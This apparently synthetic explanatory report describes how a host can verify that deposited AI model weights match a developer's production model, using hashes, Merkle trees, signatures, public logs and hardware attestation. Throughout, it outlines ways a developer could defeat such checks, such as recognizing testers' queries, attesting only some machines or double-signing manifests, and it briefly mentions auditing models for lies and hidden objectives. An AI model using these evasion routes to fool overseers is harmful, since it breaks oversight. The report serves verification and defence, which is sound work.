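# Checking that AI model weights deposited with an outside host match the models developers deploy

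## What a deposited model copy is and what counts as a match

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let the public send text to their models and read the replies, but keep the models themselves on machines they control. Outsiders who want to study how these models work internally depend on the developer for access. A developer can grant it by depositing a copy of the model with an independent institution, which runs the copy for researchers without letting them take it away. Findings about the copy apply to the public product only if the two match, and "match" can mean several things.

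A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of the calculation, they determine what the model computes. Meta's openly released Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A checkpoint is the set of weights at one point in training or at release, and a developer accumulates many. The production model is the set of weights used to answer real users' requests at a given time.

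Users interact with those weights only through a serving system, which consists of the inference code that carries out the calculation, the number format it uses, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before each conversation), filters that block some requests or replies, and routing software that decides which of several models gets a request. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make the same distinction between a model and a system in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, and add that one model can underlie many systems with different risks.

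### Why researchers want the weights

An API, the channel through which outside programs send requests to a model, returns replies and sometimes a few of the probabilities behind them. A researcher with the weights can also record activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes layer by layer as it processes a prompt, and look for patterns that represent concepts. The researcher can steer the model by adding chosen numbers to the activations and watching how the output changes, or copy activations from one run into another to find which part of the network causes an answer. Fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on new examples, shows how easily its behavior changes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts such techniques by the access each one needs and argues that inspecting internals can reveal harmful capabilities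 that a particular deployment happens to hide.

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models. They found eight broad uses. Five were impossible without weights, and two more, fine-tuning and examining internals, mostly required them. The eighth was prompting, which was nearly all that the closed-model papers did. Because the team searched for papers that needed weights, its count shows what weights make possible but is little evidence of how much each use matters.

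The evidence on that question is mixed. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model it could see. For measuring a classifier's bias between two groups, the number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access. For detecting lies by four large language models, most of the gain from access came from seeing one hidden layer. Access was decisive in a third task, which is close to the matching problem. The auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. That experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, so it is unclear how far the result holds for large language models. Goyal and colleagues also describe an auditing game in which a team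 with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only an API did not, though the training data may have helped the winning team as much as the weights did.

Needs also differ by field, as Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, found from interviews and a review of the literature. For interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, the lack of access has steered the choice of subject. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, complained that work on reasoning models had settled on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, although OpenAI had deployed such models earlier, because OpenAI's were closed to inspection. (The lead author directs a research host that would gain from a change of policy.)

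### Deposit with an outside host

A deposited copy is the set of model weights, and any code that comes with them, that a developer places with an outside institution, called the host. A deposit differs from the "research API" that Bucknall and Trager proposed, which a developer could run itself. A developer that runs the API also decides, from day to day, which model answers queries, whereas a host that runs its own machines can at least be sure that nobody has swapped the deposited copy since it arrived.

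A deposited copy does not change. This helps researchers because, as Miller and colleagues point out, nobody can replicate findings based on old versions once developers retire them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to the same version after updates supersede it (*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). But as the developer updates the deployed product, the copy represents it less accurately.

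The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the nearest thing to a ready-made host. It is a computing service for which the US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University. Researchers send it code, which it runs inside the model's computation, and it returns only the results. In a founding memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) called the service a "neutral host" and foresaw closed models joining later, with caps on outgoing data so tight that stealing a very large model would take months or years. The service began with open models, and the models shown in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* are open ones such as Llama-3.1-405B. Bau's memo discusses theft in some detail but gives no procedure for checking a closed model against the developer's product. Anyone can compare the host's copy of an open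 model with the published file, but a closed model has no published file to compare against.

Closed models have run on outside machines for other purposes. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* had described the plan as a shared resource for three laboratories. Scientists there use the model to study topics such as the aging of plutonium, and neither announcement mentions studying the model itself.

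Outsiders rarely get deep access to models in any form. A table by the Future of Life Institute covering eight developers lists one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had employee-level access at Anthropic in 2024. For the other seven companies it lists only openly released weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations on hardware-protected machines, but as of January 2026 only on small systems outside production. There has also been a double-blind pilot with Google's Gemini. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Depositing a closed production model for research on its internals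 therefore still appears to be only a proposal.

### Three claims that "match" can stand for

Someone who says that a deposited copy matches may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The file claim is that the host holds the exact file the developer named. Checking it only requires comparing two files, so the parties can settle it on the day of deposit. It stays settled as long as the host keeps its copy unchanged.

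The production claim is that the developer's service is running the deposited file as of a stated date, on machines the host does not control. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping records that would support this claim. These records should link an approved model version to a specific deployment and include the time, the place, and the prompts, settings and guardrails in use.

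The carry-over claim is that what researchers find in the file holds for what users meet. This is the one the public cares about.

None of the three claims guarantees the next. A host can hold a perfect copy of a checkpoint that the developer stopped using in production last month. Production can also run the same file behind a filter that removes the behavior researchers are studying. The carry-over claim can be true even when the production claim is false, depending on the finding. After a small patch, a finding about how the model represents medical terms may well still hold, while a finding that it refuses a certain request may not. Comparing files can't settle whether a finding carries over. Treating the file claim as the carry-over claim is an example of what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", the mistake of judging a whole system or company from one part of it.

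### Where a copy can differ from production

A difference can arise in the weights or in any layer of the serving system.

| Layer | How the copy and production can differ | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer has retrained or patched the production model since the deposit | Any finding may be out of date |
| Number format | Production computes with fewer bits per number (quantization) to save money | Outputs shift slightly, and most findings probably survive |
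| Inference code | The two programs round or order their arithmetic differently | Close choices between two words can flip |
| System prompt | Production adds instructions that the host leaves out | Behavior can change a great deal with the weights untouched |
| Filters | Separate software blocks some requests or replies | The copy may produce text that no user ever sees |
| Routing | Production sends some requests to another model | Findings apply only to the traffic that reaches the deposited model |

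Suppose a developer deposits a model with a university, and both sides confirm that the file is identical to the one in production. A researcher asks the university's copy how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous, and it gives a number. A customer who types the same question into the developer's app gets advice to ring a pharmacist, because the developer has used the system prompt to instruct the model never to discuss doses. If the researcher reports that the model gives out doses, that finding doesn't hold for the app, even though the weights are the same.

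An agreement to hand over weights need not cover the other layers, such as system prompts, filters and inference servers, which Hurel and colleagues list as separate kinds of access. These settings can also change separately from the weights. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) documents a model whose context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, grew from 1,048,576 tokens in preview to 1,310,720 in production. An examiner who tests a preview version against the production settings can wrongly conclude that two related models are unrelated.

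### Error, change and substitution

Mismatches have three kinds of cause, and the strength of evidence needed depends on which of them a host wants to rule out.

The mildest cause of a mismatch is honest error, such as when an engineer uploads last week's checkpoint or forgets a file the model needs. The developer wants a match as much as the host does, so a simple check that both sides run openly will usually catch the mistake.

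With later change, the deposited copy matched the production model on the day of deposit but stopped matching when the developer updated only the production model. This can happen without any wrongdoing. A single check, however rigorous, cannot rule it out, so the host needs dated evidence and has to renew it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

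Deliberate substitution is much harder to rule out. A developer might deposit a better-behaved model than the one it sells, or quietly serve a cheaper one. The developer's own records prove little, because the developer writes them. The developer could also learn to recognize a tester's queries and use the deposited version to answer only those. Evidence against substitution has to come from something the developer cannot forge, or from tests it cannot distinguish from ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels for audits that rise in a similar way, from largely taking a company at its word to withstanding active deception.

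A test that finds a difference rarely shows which of these causes produced it, because a wrong upload and a secret swap can affect the outputs in the same way.

### Terms for reading the test results

Many tests for a match compare the models' outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is about −0.69 for a probability of one half and about −4.6 for one in a hundred. Log probabilities are useful for comparing models because they can differ even when the visible text is the same.

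The program then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has raw score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If the only two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being drawn at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always takes the highest-scoring token. Above 0, the same model can give different answers to the same question, so two different answers do not prove that they came from different models.

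*CertClaim* (2026) describes the usual statistical procedure. An auditor collects replies from the claimed model in a reference configuration and sends the same prompts to the service under suspicion. The auditor then runs an equality test, which tests the assumption that both sets of replies come from the same distribution. The test yields a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the assumption is true, and the auditor declares a mismatch if the p-value is at or below a threshold such as 0.05. Because the procedure relies on the deployment staying fixed, a new system prompt can lead the auditor to declare a mismatch even when the weights are unchanged.

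The false-positive rate is the share of true matches that a test wrongly flags. A threshold of 0.05 is meant to keep this rate at 5%. At that rate, a test run daily would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the models always matched. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference, and it depends on the size of the difference and the number of prompts. Suppose a patch changes the answer to one prompt in a hundred, and each model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. A test with 100 random prompts then has a 63% chance of including at least one changed answer, and a test with 300 has a 95% chance. If a test has low power, a finding of "no difference" is weak evidence of a match.

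AUC, also written AUROC, measures how well a test separates matching from non-matching models across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen mismatch gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen match, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A test with a high AUC can still have poor power at the very low false-positive rates that a public accusation would require. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common mismatches are. Suppose 10 deposits in 1,000 are mismatched and a test has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. It will flag 9 of the mismatched deposits and about 50 of the sound ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be real.

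## Hashes and signatures of weight files

Comparing files doesn't require statistics, because a file is the same each time a program reads it. The developer and the host only need to compare short fingerprints, called hashes, to check whether their copies match.

### How a hash identifies a file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the usual way to compute a hash. The program first pads the file so that it divides evenly into blocks, which for SHA-256 are 64 bytes long. It feeds the first block and a fixed starting value into a compression function, which mixes them into a 32-byte result. It then mixes that result with the second block, and so on to the end of the file, where the last result is the hash. Each step depends on the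 one before, so changing one bit of one weight gives an entirely different hash.

A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash, so a developer cannot prepare a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one that both match a published hash. It also makes it infeasible to work back from a hash to a file that produces it, so a developer can publish the hash of a closed model without revealing its weights.

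A published hash works as a commitment to a particular model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose customers want to know that it still uses the model that passed an audit. In the formal version, the company publishes a value computed from the model and a random number. This commitment must be binding, so the company cannot later produce a different model that matches it, and hiding, so it reveals nothing about the model. A plain hash is binding but hides slightly less, because anyone who already has a candidate file can hash it and compare. The comparison would expose a company selling an unmodified open model under its own name. A developer that adds a random number must give it to the host along with the weights so that the host can recompute the commitment.

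### Checking part of a very large file

To compute a single hash of a large weight file, a program has to work through the blocks in order, and nobody can check one part of the file without reading all of it. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The program cuts the file into chunks and hashes each one separately. It then joins neighboring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. The root commits the developer to the contents and order of all the chunks.

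A model with one trillion weights of one byte each makes a 1-terabyte file. Splitting the file into 64-megabyte chunks gives 15,625 chunks, whose hashes are the leaves of the tree. Each level of pairing roughly halves the number of hashes, so it takes 14 levels to reach the root (2¹⁴ is 16,384).

The holder proves that a chunk belongs to the committed file by supplying the chunk and 14 hashes. The checker hashes the chunk and combines the result with the first supplied hash, which belongs to the neighboring chunk, to get the hash one level up. The checker then combines that with the next supplied hash, and after 14 such steps compares the result with the published root. The 14 hashes take 448 bytes, while a full list of chunk hashes would take 500,000 bytes. Since even the full list is small, the tree is mainly useful to someone who wants to store only the root.

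A hash tree lets an outside party check a copy of the weights by sampling it, even if that party isn't allowed to have the copy. A regulator could ask the host for 500 random chunks and check each against the developer's published root. If 1% of the chunks differ from the committed file, the chance that all 500 checks miss them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The regulator has to choose the chunks unpredictably, because a host that knew the choice beforehand could keep just those chunks intact.

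Sampling is much less likely to detect a small change. If only one chunk differs, 500 checks have about a 3% chance of finding it. Retraining usually alters weights throughout a model, but an edit aimed at one behavior might change only a few chunks. The host has the whole file, so it should hash all of it at least once.

Hashing large weight files is practical. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed SHA-256 on files of up to 140 gigabytes. Hashing a file of that size while it downloaded changed the total time by less than 0.1%. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because it required reading the whole file from disk again. At the same disk speed, hashing a 1-terabyte file after download would take a little over two hours.

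Merkle trees also help locate changes. Two parties with different versions can compare roots, then the two hashes below the root, and keep following the branches that differ until they reach the altered chunks. A host that receives an updated model could use this method to measure how much of the file the developer has changed, although the share of changed bytes is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior has changed.

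### Signing a release

A hash identifies a file but does not show who vouches for it, so the developer adds a digital signature. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A signing program uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that hash, because nobody without the private key can make a signature that passes this check.

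A deposit could use these tools as follows:

1. On the day of release, the developer hashes every file that makes up the model and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest and publishes its hash with the date, the model's name and its version.
3. It sends the files and the signed manifest to the host.
4. The host checks the signature, hashes the files it received and compares each result with the manifest.
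5. The host repeats the comparison whenever it loads the model for research.

The date in step 2 matters because a developer that commits only when it makes the deposit, perhaps months after release, can choose then which file to commit to. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed system for auditing language model services, therefore has the provider publish a hash of its full-precision reference model at deployment, while keeping the model secret. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing even earlier, as soon as a model exists, because a malicious insider could alter it between the end of training and publication.

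Step 5 covers the host's side. CoSAI advises checking the files just before a program loads the model from disk into memory. Kliukovkin points out that other software on the same machine could still alter the files between the check and the loading. Gan and Ghodsi reduce this risk by hashing weights as they arrive in the memory of the graphics processor that runs the model. They report that their method is up to 269 times as fast as one that runs on the main processor, which would make it practical to check before every use.

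### Changes that alter the hash and changes that alter the model

A hash depends on bytes, while researchers care about what the model computes. The two can come apart in both directions.

| Change | Hash of the weight files | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the same weights into a different number of files | Changes | Same |
| Saving the same weights in another file format | Changes | Same |
| Storing 16-bit weights in 32 bits each, with the same values | Changes | Same |
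| Quantization to fewer bits | Changes | Slightly different |
| Fine-tuning merged into the weights | Changes | Different |
| Fine-tuning kept in a separate add-on file | Same | Different when the add-on is loaded |

The upper rows of the table produce false alarms. Developers often rearrange weights for production, for example by splitting them among processors. This changes the files' hashes even though every number stays the same. Current signing software does not correct for this. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main open-source tool, the program hashes files and parts of files but not yet the individual arrays of weights inside them. The signature also covers file names, so renaming a file makes the check fail.

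The case in the last row can produce false reassurance. One common fine-tuning method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, which the serving program adds in as it runs. If the manifest lists only the original weights, the host's copy will match it even though customers are using a noticeably different model. The manifest therefore has to include every file that affects the output, including the extra numbers, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

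One remedy for the false alarms is a standard file layout. If developer and host agree on the format, the order of the arrays and the size of each file, equal weights give equal hashes. They could start with ModelPack, a vendor-neutral specification for packaging models from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025). Another option is to hash each array by its name, shape, number format and values, regardless of which file contains it. Gan and Ghodsi compute a separate hash for each layer of a network once it is in memory, partly so that an auditor can see which layers a developer retrained.

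Quantization needs a different remedy because it changes the numbers themselves. A simple method finds the largest weight in a group, uses it to set a step size, and rounds every weight in the group to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest weight is 1.27 and the format allows whole numbers up to 127, the step is 0.01. A weight of 0.4567 is then stored as 46 and read back as 0.46. Rounding discards the remaining digits, so nobody can recover the original weights from the production file.

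The host can rerun the conversion, though. The developer deposits the full-precision master and the conversion program, and commits to the hashes of both the master and the production file. If the host's output has the same hash as the production file, the host knows that the developer made the production file by quantizing the master, with no further training. Researchers can then study either version.

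For this to work, the conversion has to give the same bytes each time. Rounding to the nearest step is easy to repeat, but some methods choose their rounding by running sample text through the model. To repeat those, the host needs the same text, random seed, software versions and possibly the same type of processor. If even one weight rounds differently, the hash won't match. The developer would be wise to deposit the production file as well, so that the host can count how many weights differ and by how much. A few differences of one step each would suggest an imperfect rerun, but the developer would need to explain large differences concentrated in certain layers.

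### Model-signing standards

Software publishers have signed their programs for many years, and a standard now exists for signing models. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presented signing software backed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the signature format, a signed list of files and hashes kept in a separate file beside the model. The signature works with any model format and can cover weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets together.

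OMS supports ordinary keys, company certificates, and Sigstore, an open-source signing service that lets developers sign without having to protect a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training software authenticates through an existing login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, so anyone can check them after the certificate expires.

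Publishers of downloadable models have begun to use the standard. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025 carries an OMS signature. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature does not cover the earlier period that worries CoSAI. IBM signs its Granite models, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. The signing tool's developers still labeled it alpha software in October 2025.

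Verification of model files has lagged behind signing. In July 2026, Kliukovkin found that operators still had to set up verification of downloaded models by hand. An add-on from Red Hat, a software company, can check signatures when a model starts up, but only on files already in place. Kliukovkin proposed building the check into the step where KServe, a widely used program for serving models, downloads the weights. In the strict setting, the service would not start if the hash was wrong or the signature was missing, since an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. KServe's community was still reviewing the design.

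The same analysis describes how an old version can pass a signature check as easily as the current one, because a valid signature shows only that the developer signed the file at some time. A host that checks only for a valid signature could therefore accept last year's model as this year's. Kliukovkin proposes that the check also require the expected model name and version, but treats proving that a version is current as an unsolved problem. For a host, the simplest solution is to require that the file match the hash the developer published for a specific release.

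In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a standard that says developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others, so that recipients can check the components. A host that receives a deposit seems to be such a recipient. The provision does little for users who reach a closed model only through an API, because they never receive a component to check.

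All of these tools were designed to protect a trusting recipient from someone who tampers with a model on its way from the producer. In a deposit, however, the developer itself may substitute a different model, and its signature on the substitute would be valid. The signature still has some value, because the developer can't plausibly disown a false statement it has signed. CoSAI relies on this when it treats signatures as claims by an identified party, who loses trust if a claim turns out to be false. But the signature doesn't help anyone discover that the claim is false.

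### Public logs

A dishonest developer could sign two manifests for the same version and give one to the host and the other to a regulator. Each recipient's copy of the weights would match the manifest it received, so they would have to compare manifests to detect the deception. A public log lets them do this without contacting each other. It is a list of signed entries that the operator can add to but cannot remove from without being noticed. If the host and the regulator accept only hashes that appear in the log, both manifests must be in it, and anyone who reads it can find them.

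The design comes from the web, where public logs expose certificates issued for a website without its owner's knowledge. IETF's *RFC 9162*, the 2021 standard for those logs, builds them on Merkle trees. Each entry is a leaf, and the operator regularly signs and publishes the current root. A short list of hashes proves that an entry is in the tree, just as it proves that a chunk is in a weight file. Another short list proves that a later tree contains all of an earlier one unchanged. If the operator has issued a receipt for an entry and cannot later prove that the entry is in the tree, the receipt is evidence against the operator.

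The log's operator could still show different histories to different people. *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* (Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul, 2026) studies this problem in messaging apps, which use similar logs for users' encryption keys. The paper observes that the protection holds only if everyone sees the same history, and that detection currently depends on a few outside auditors. The usual defense, described in transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, is a group of independent witnesses who check that each new root extends the last one and compare what they have seen.

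Sigstore's log, Rekor, is the obvious candidate for models. Its second version became generally available with a log that opened in October 2025. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes one NVIDIA project that already uses this version by default. According to Sigstore's announcement, *Rekor v2 GA*, built-in witnessing was still to come, and Sigstore will start new logs periodically and eventually shut down old ones. A host that keeps models for years should therefore store the proof of each entry next to the weights, as Sigstore advises.

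Relying on several logs is safer than relying on one if the checking software counts them correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a Sigstore library that let a single compromised log satisfy a rule requiring several. The developers have fixed the flaw.

A log reveals a double commitment only if someone checks it. Sigstore tells signers to watch for entries under their own names so they can spot impostors. In a deposit scheme, the host or a regulator would also have to watch the developer's entries and ask it to account for each one. Rekor's second version doesn't store the signed statements, so an observer may see that a developer signed something without learning which model it was. The developer would also need to publish the manifests, or at least show them to the host.

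### Hashes as part of a model's name

Some software projects already let outsiders check a finished program against its source code. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Several people can build it independently and compare hashes, which would reveal whether the publisher had added anything. A software bill of materials identifies exactly what a release contains by listing its components and their hashes.

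One proposal would give AI models a similar identity. At present, the model behind a name like "Model 4.5" can change from one day to the next. Under the proposal, each deployed version would carry a hash in its model ID, so that a developer could not replace the weights and keep the name. The developer would also place an identical copy in escrow and promise in advance when it would be made public, for instance once open models had overtaken it in every monitored area of risk. Once the copy was public, people could check the hash and the developer's earlier safety tests.

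Closed models lack most of what makes hashes and signatures work for software. The public can't recompute a hash without the file, so only the developer can check it until the escrow opens. A deposit would partly solve this by giving one independent institution the file. The weights also can't be rebuilt from source. Repeating a large training run would cost about as much as the original, and tiny differences in arithmetic between runs would lead to different weights, so a developer could at most offer hashed records of how training went. Only the later conversion from master to production format is reproducible.

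Developers may also object for commercial reasons. Publishing a new hash for every change would let competitors see how often a company updates its models, and let customers see when two products with different names are the same. Companies that test several variants at once would have to publish a hash for each and say which users got which. Anyone checking whether research on a deposited copy still applies would need exactly this information. Developers might more readily agree to a private arrangement in which the host sees every new hash and the public sees only that the series is unbroken.

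### The file on deposit and the file in use

A matching hash shows that the deposited copy is the file the developer committed to, but not that the production service loads the same file. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that Sigstore signs model files in storage and does not cover a running model's outputs. An API reply contains nothing that connects it to a hash.

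Without evidence of which weights its machines have loaded, a developer could hash, sign, log and deposit one file and use another to answer its customers, and every check on the file would still pass. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to control training data, suggests a way to address this for developers that rent their computers. The trust would send the hash of the approved weights to the cloud company, which would compare it with the file the developer installs. The check works only if the cloud company is honest and can see what the developer loads, and the paper acknowledges that it fails when the developer uses its own hardware. Special hardware can report the hash of the weights a machine has loaded, but that is evidence about the machine and needs separate scrutiny.

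## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs of the running model

Some processors can sign a statement about what a computer has loaded, using a key the computer's owner cannot read. This technique, remote attestation, could connect a published hash to a running service. It relies on an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, a design for serving models from enclaves, lists their main properties: the operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce signed proof that it is running the expected code.

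Enclaves are meant for customers who rent a computer and don't trust the company that runs it. In a check on a production model, the developer being checked may run the machine, so the protection has to hold against the operator.

### How a machine attests to its software

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain attestation in enough detail to follow it from the factory to the final check.

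1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate vouching for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the application. These hashes are known as measurements.
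3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for encrypted connections.
4. The verifier, meaning anyone who wants to check the machine, sends a new random number.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the enclave's public key and the random number.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms the random number and compares each measurement with the value it expects. It sends confidential data only if everything agrees.

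The random number stops an operator from reusing an old report made when the machine was still running approved software. The enclave's public key stops the operator from showing a genuine report from one machine and connecting the verifier to another, because only the machine that made the report can read messages encrypted with that key.

If the software is open and its build is reproducible, the verifier can compile it and compute the expected measurements, or rely on someone else who has. Otherwise a measurement shows that the machine is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. Even a correct measurement gives little assurance if the program lets an administrator log in and change things after the chip has signed. Trask and colleagues therefore require an operating system without remote log-in and applications that cannot freely send data out.

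### Adding the weights to the report

These six steps need not involve the model. Attestation, as NVIDIA describes it, is typically a one-time event at start-up, but weight files are so large that a machine usually loads them after it has started. The same inference program could therefore load different models and the attestation report would be identical.

One remedy is to have the attested program hash the weights as it loads them and ask the chip for a further report that includes the hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, and its chip signs the software measurements together with data supplied by the program. The verifier has to inspect the program's code, because the chip would also sign a hash that the developer had typed in rather than computed from the weights. Alternatively, the developer could write the expected hash into the program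 and have it load only a file that matches. The ordinary software measurement would then also cover the choice of model.

What a verifier can conclude depends on the contents of the report, assuming that the chip is sound and the code does what it should:

| Contents of the signed report | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Software measurements | The machine started with this software, which could load any weights |
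| Software measurements and a weight hash | The machine loaded this exact file |
| The same, with the enclave's public key | The machine at the other end of the connection loaded this exact file |
| The same, with a prompt and its reply | This file produced this reply |

A developer can encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to machines whose measurements it approves. This protects the weights from theft and shows which machines may load the model, but it doesn't show which model they are using. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, similarly ties weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

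### From an audited model to a user's reply

*Attestable Audits* uses a hash of the weights to link the model that was evaluated to the one a user talks to. In an optional first step, the developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which quantizes it and publishes a signed report containing the hashes of the original and quantized versions. The report is evidence that the approved program made the quantized version from the original, so nobody has to repeat the conversion byte for byte to check it.

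In the second step, the auditor's code and test questions go into an enclave with the model. The enclave runs the test and publishes a report that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. In the third step, the developer loads a model into another enclave to serve users. This enclave hashes the model, compares the hash with the one in the audit report and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed report linking the model, the audit score, the prompt and the reply. A deposit could use the same arrangement, with the host's copy in place of the audited model.

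Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model they quantized to 4 bits, on ordinary processors in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave roughly doubled the price, and using ordinary processors instead of a GPU made it more than 20 times higher. The prototype generated fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU.

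The quantized model also scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU. Some of that gap may come from a difference in how much text the two set-ups could take in. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the paper's suggestion that auditing the quantized model is a valid approximation of auditing the full one. The signed report shows that the quantized model was derived from the full model, but it doesn't show that the two behave alike.

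GPU enclaves have since made the overhead much lower. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system that attests both the main processor and the GPU and keeps verifiable logs of the software. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, the system increased GPU computing time per request by less than 10%, excluding the slowdown from the protected hardware itself.

### Attesting every machine that answers users

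The check involves attestation by both the host and the developer, but attestation by the host is arguably less useful. The host can hash the deposited file without special hardware, so an enclave there mainly reassures the developer that researchers cannot copy the weights and take them away. To show that the deployed model matches the deposited one, the developer's production machines must attest to the same hash as the deposited copy.

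Attesting one production machine is also not enough, because a large service spreads its traffic over many machines. A developer could attest a few of them and run a cheaper model on the rest, and a list of valid reports would not show that any machines were missing.

Customers' software could close this gap by requiring a report before it sends each prompt and then encrypting the prompt with the key in that report. A machine without a valid report could not read the prompt, so it could not answer. The attested program must also be unable to pass the prompt to another model, and the verifier can establish this only by reading the program's code.

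If few customers check, outside testers can sample the service instead. When 2% of connections lead to unattested machines, a tester who opens 200 connections at random has about a 98% chance of reaching at least one of them. The developer could defeat this sampling by recognizing the testers and sending them to attested machines, but that would not work if every customer's software made the check.

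A product that routes requests among several models needs a list of approved hashes. A reply is relevant to the deposited copy only if its attestation report contains that copy's hash. A host would also want to know what share of requests goes to the model with that hash.

Not every production machine supports attestation. According to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's own AI chips (TPUs) did not yet support this kind of protection as of an October 2025 workshop. That may have changed, but developers increasingly use several clouds and makes of chip, and a scheme that covers only one leaves the rest of the service unchecked.

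*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the research nonprofit MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposes monitoring the network instead. Equipment would intercept traffic between the hardware and its users, and an automated process or a trusted third party would check claims about that traffic, including the claim that only approved models are serving users. This could help find machines that a developer had left off its list, because they too must send their replies over the network. However, the equipment would have to cover every connection, so someone would likewise have to check that no cables had been left out.

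### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

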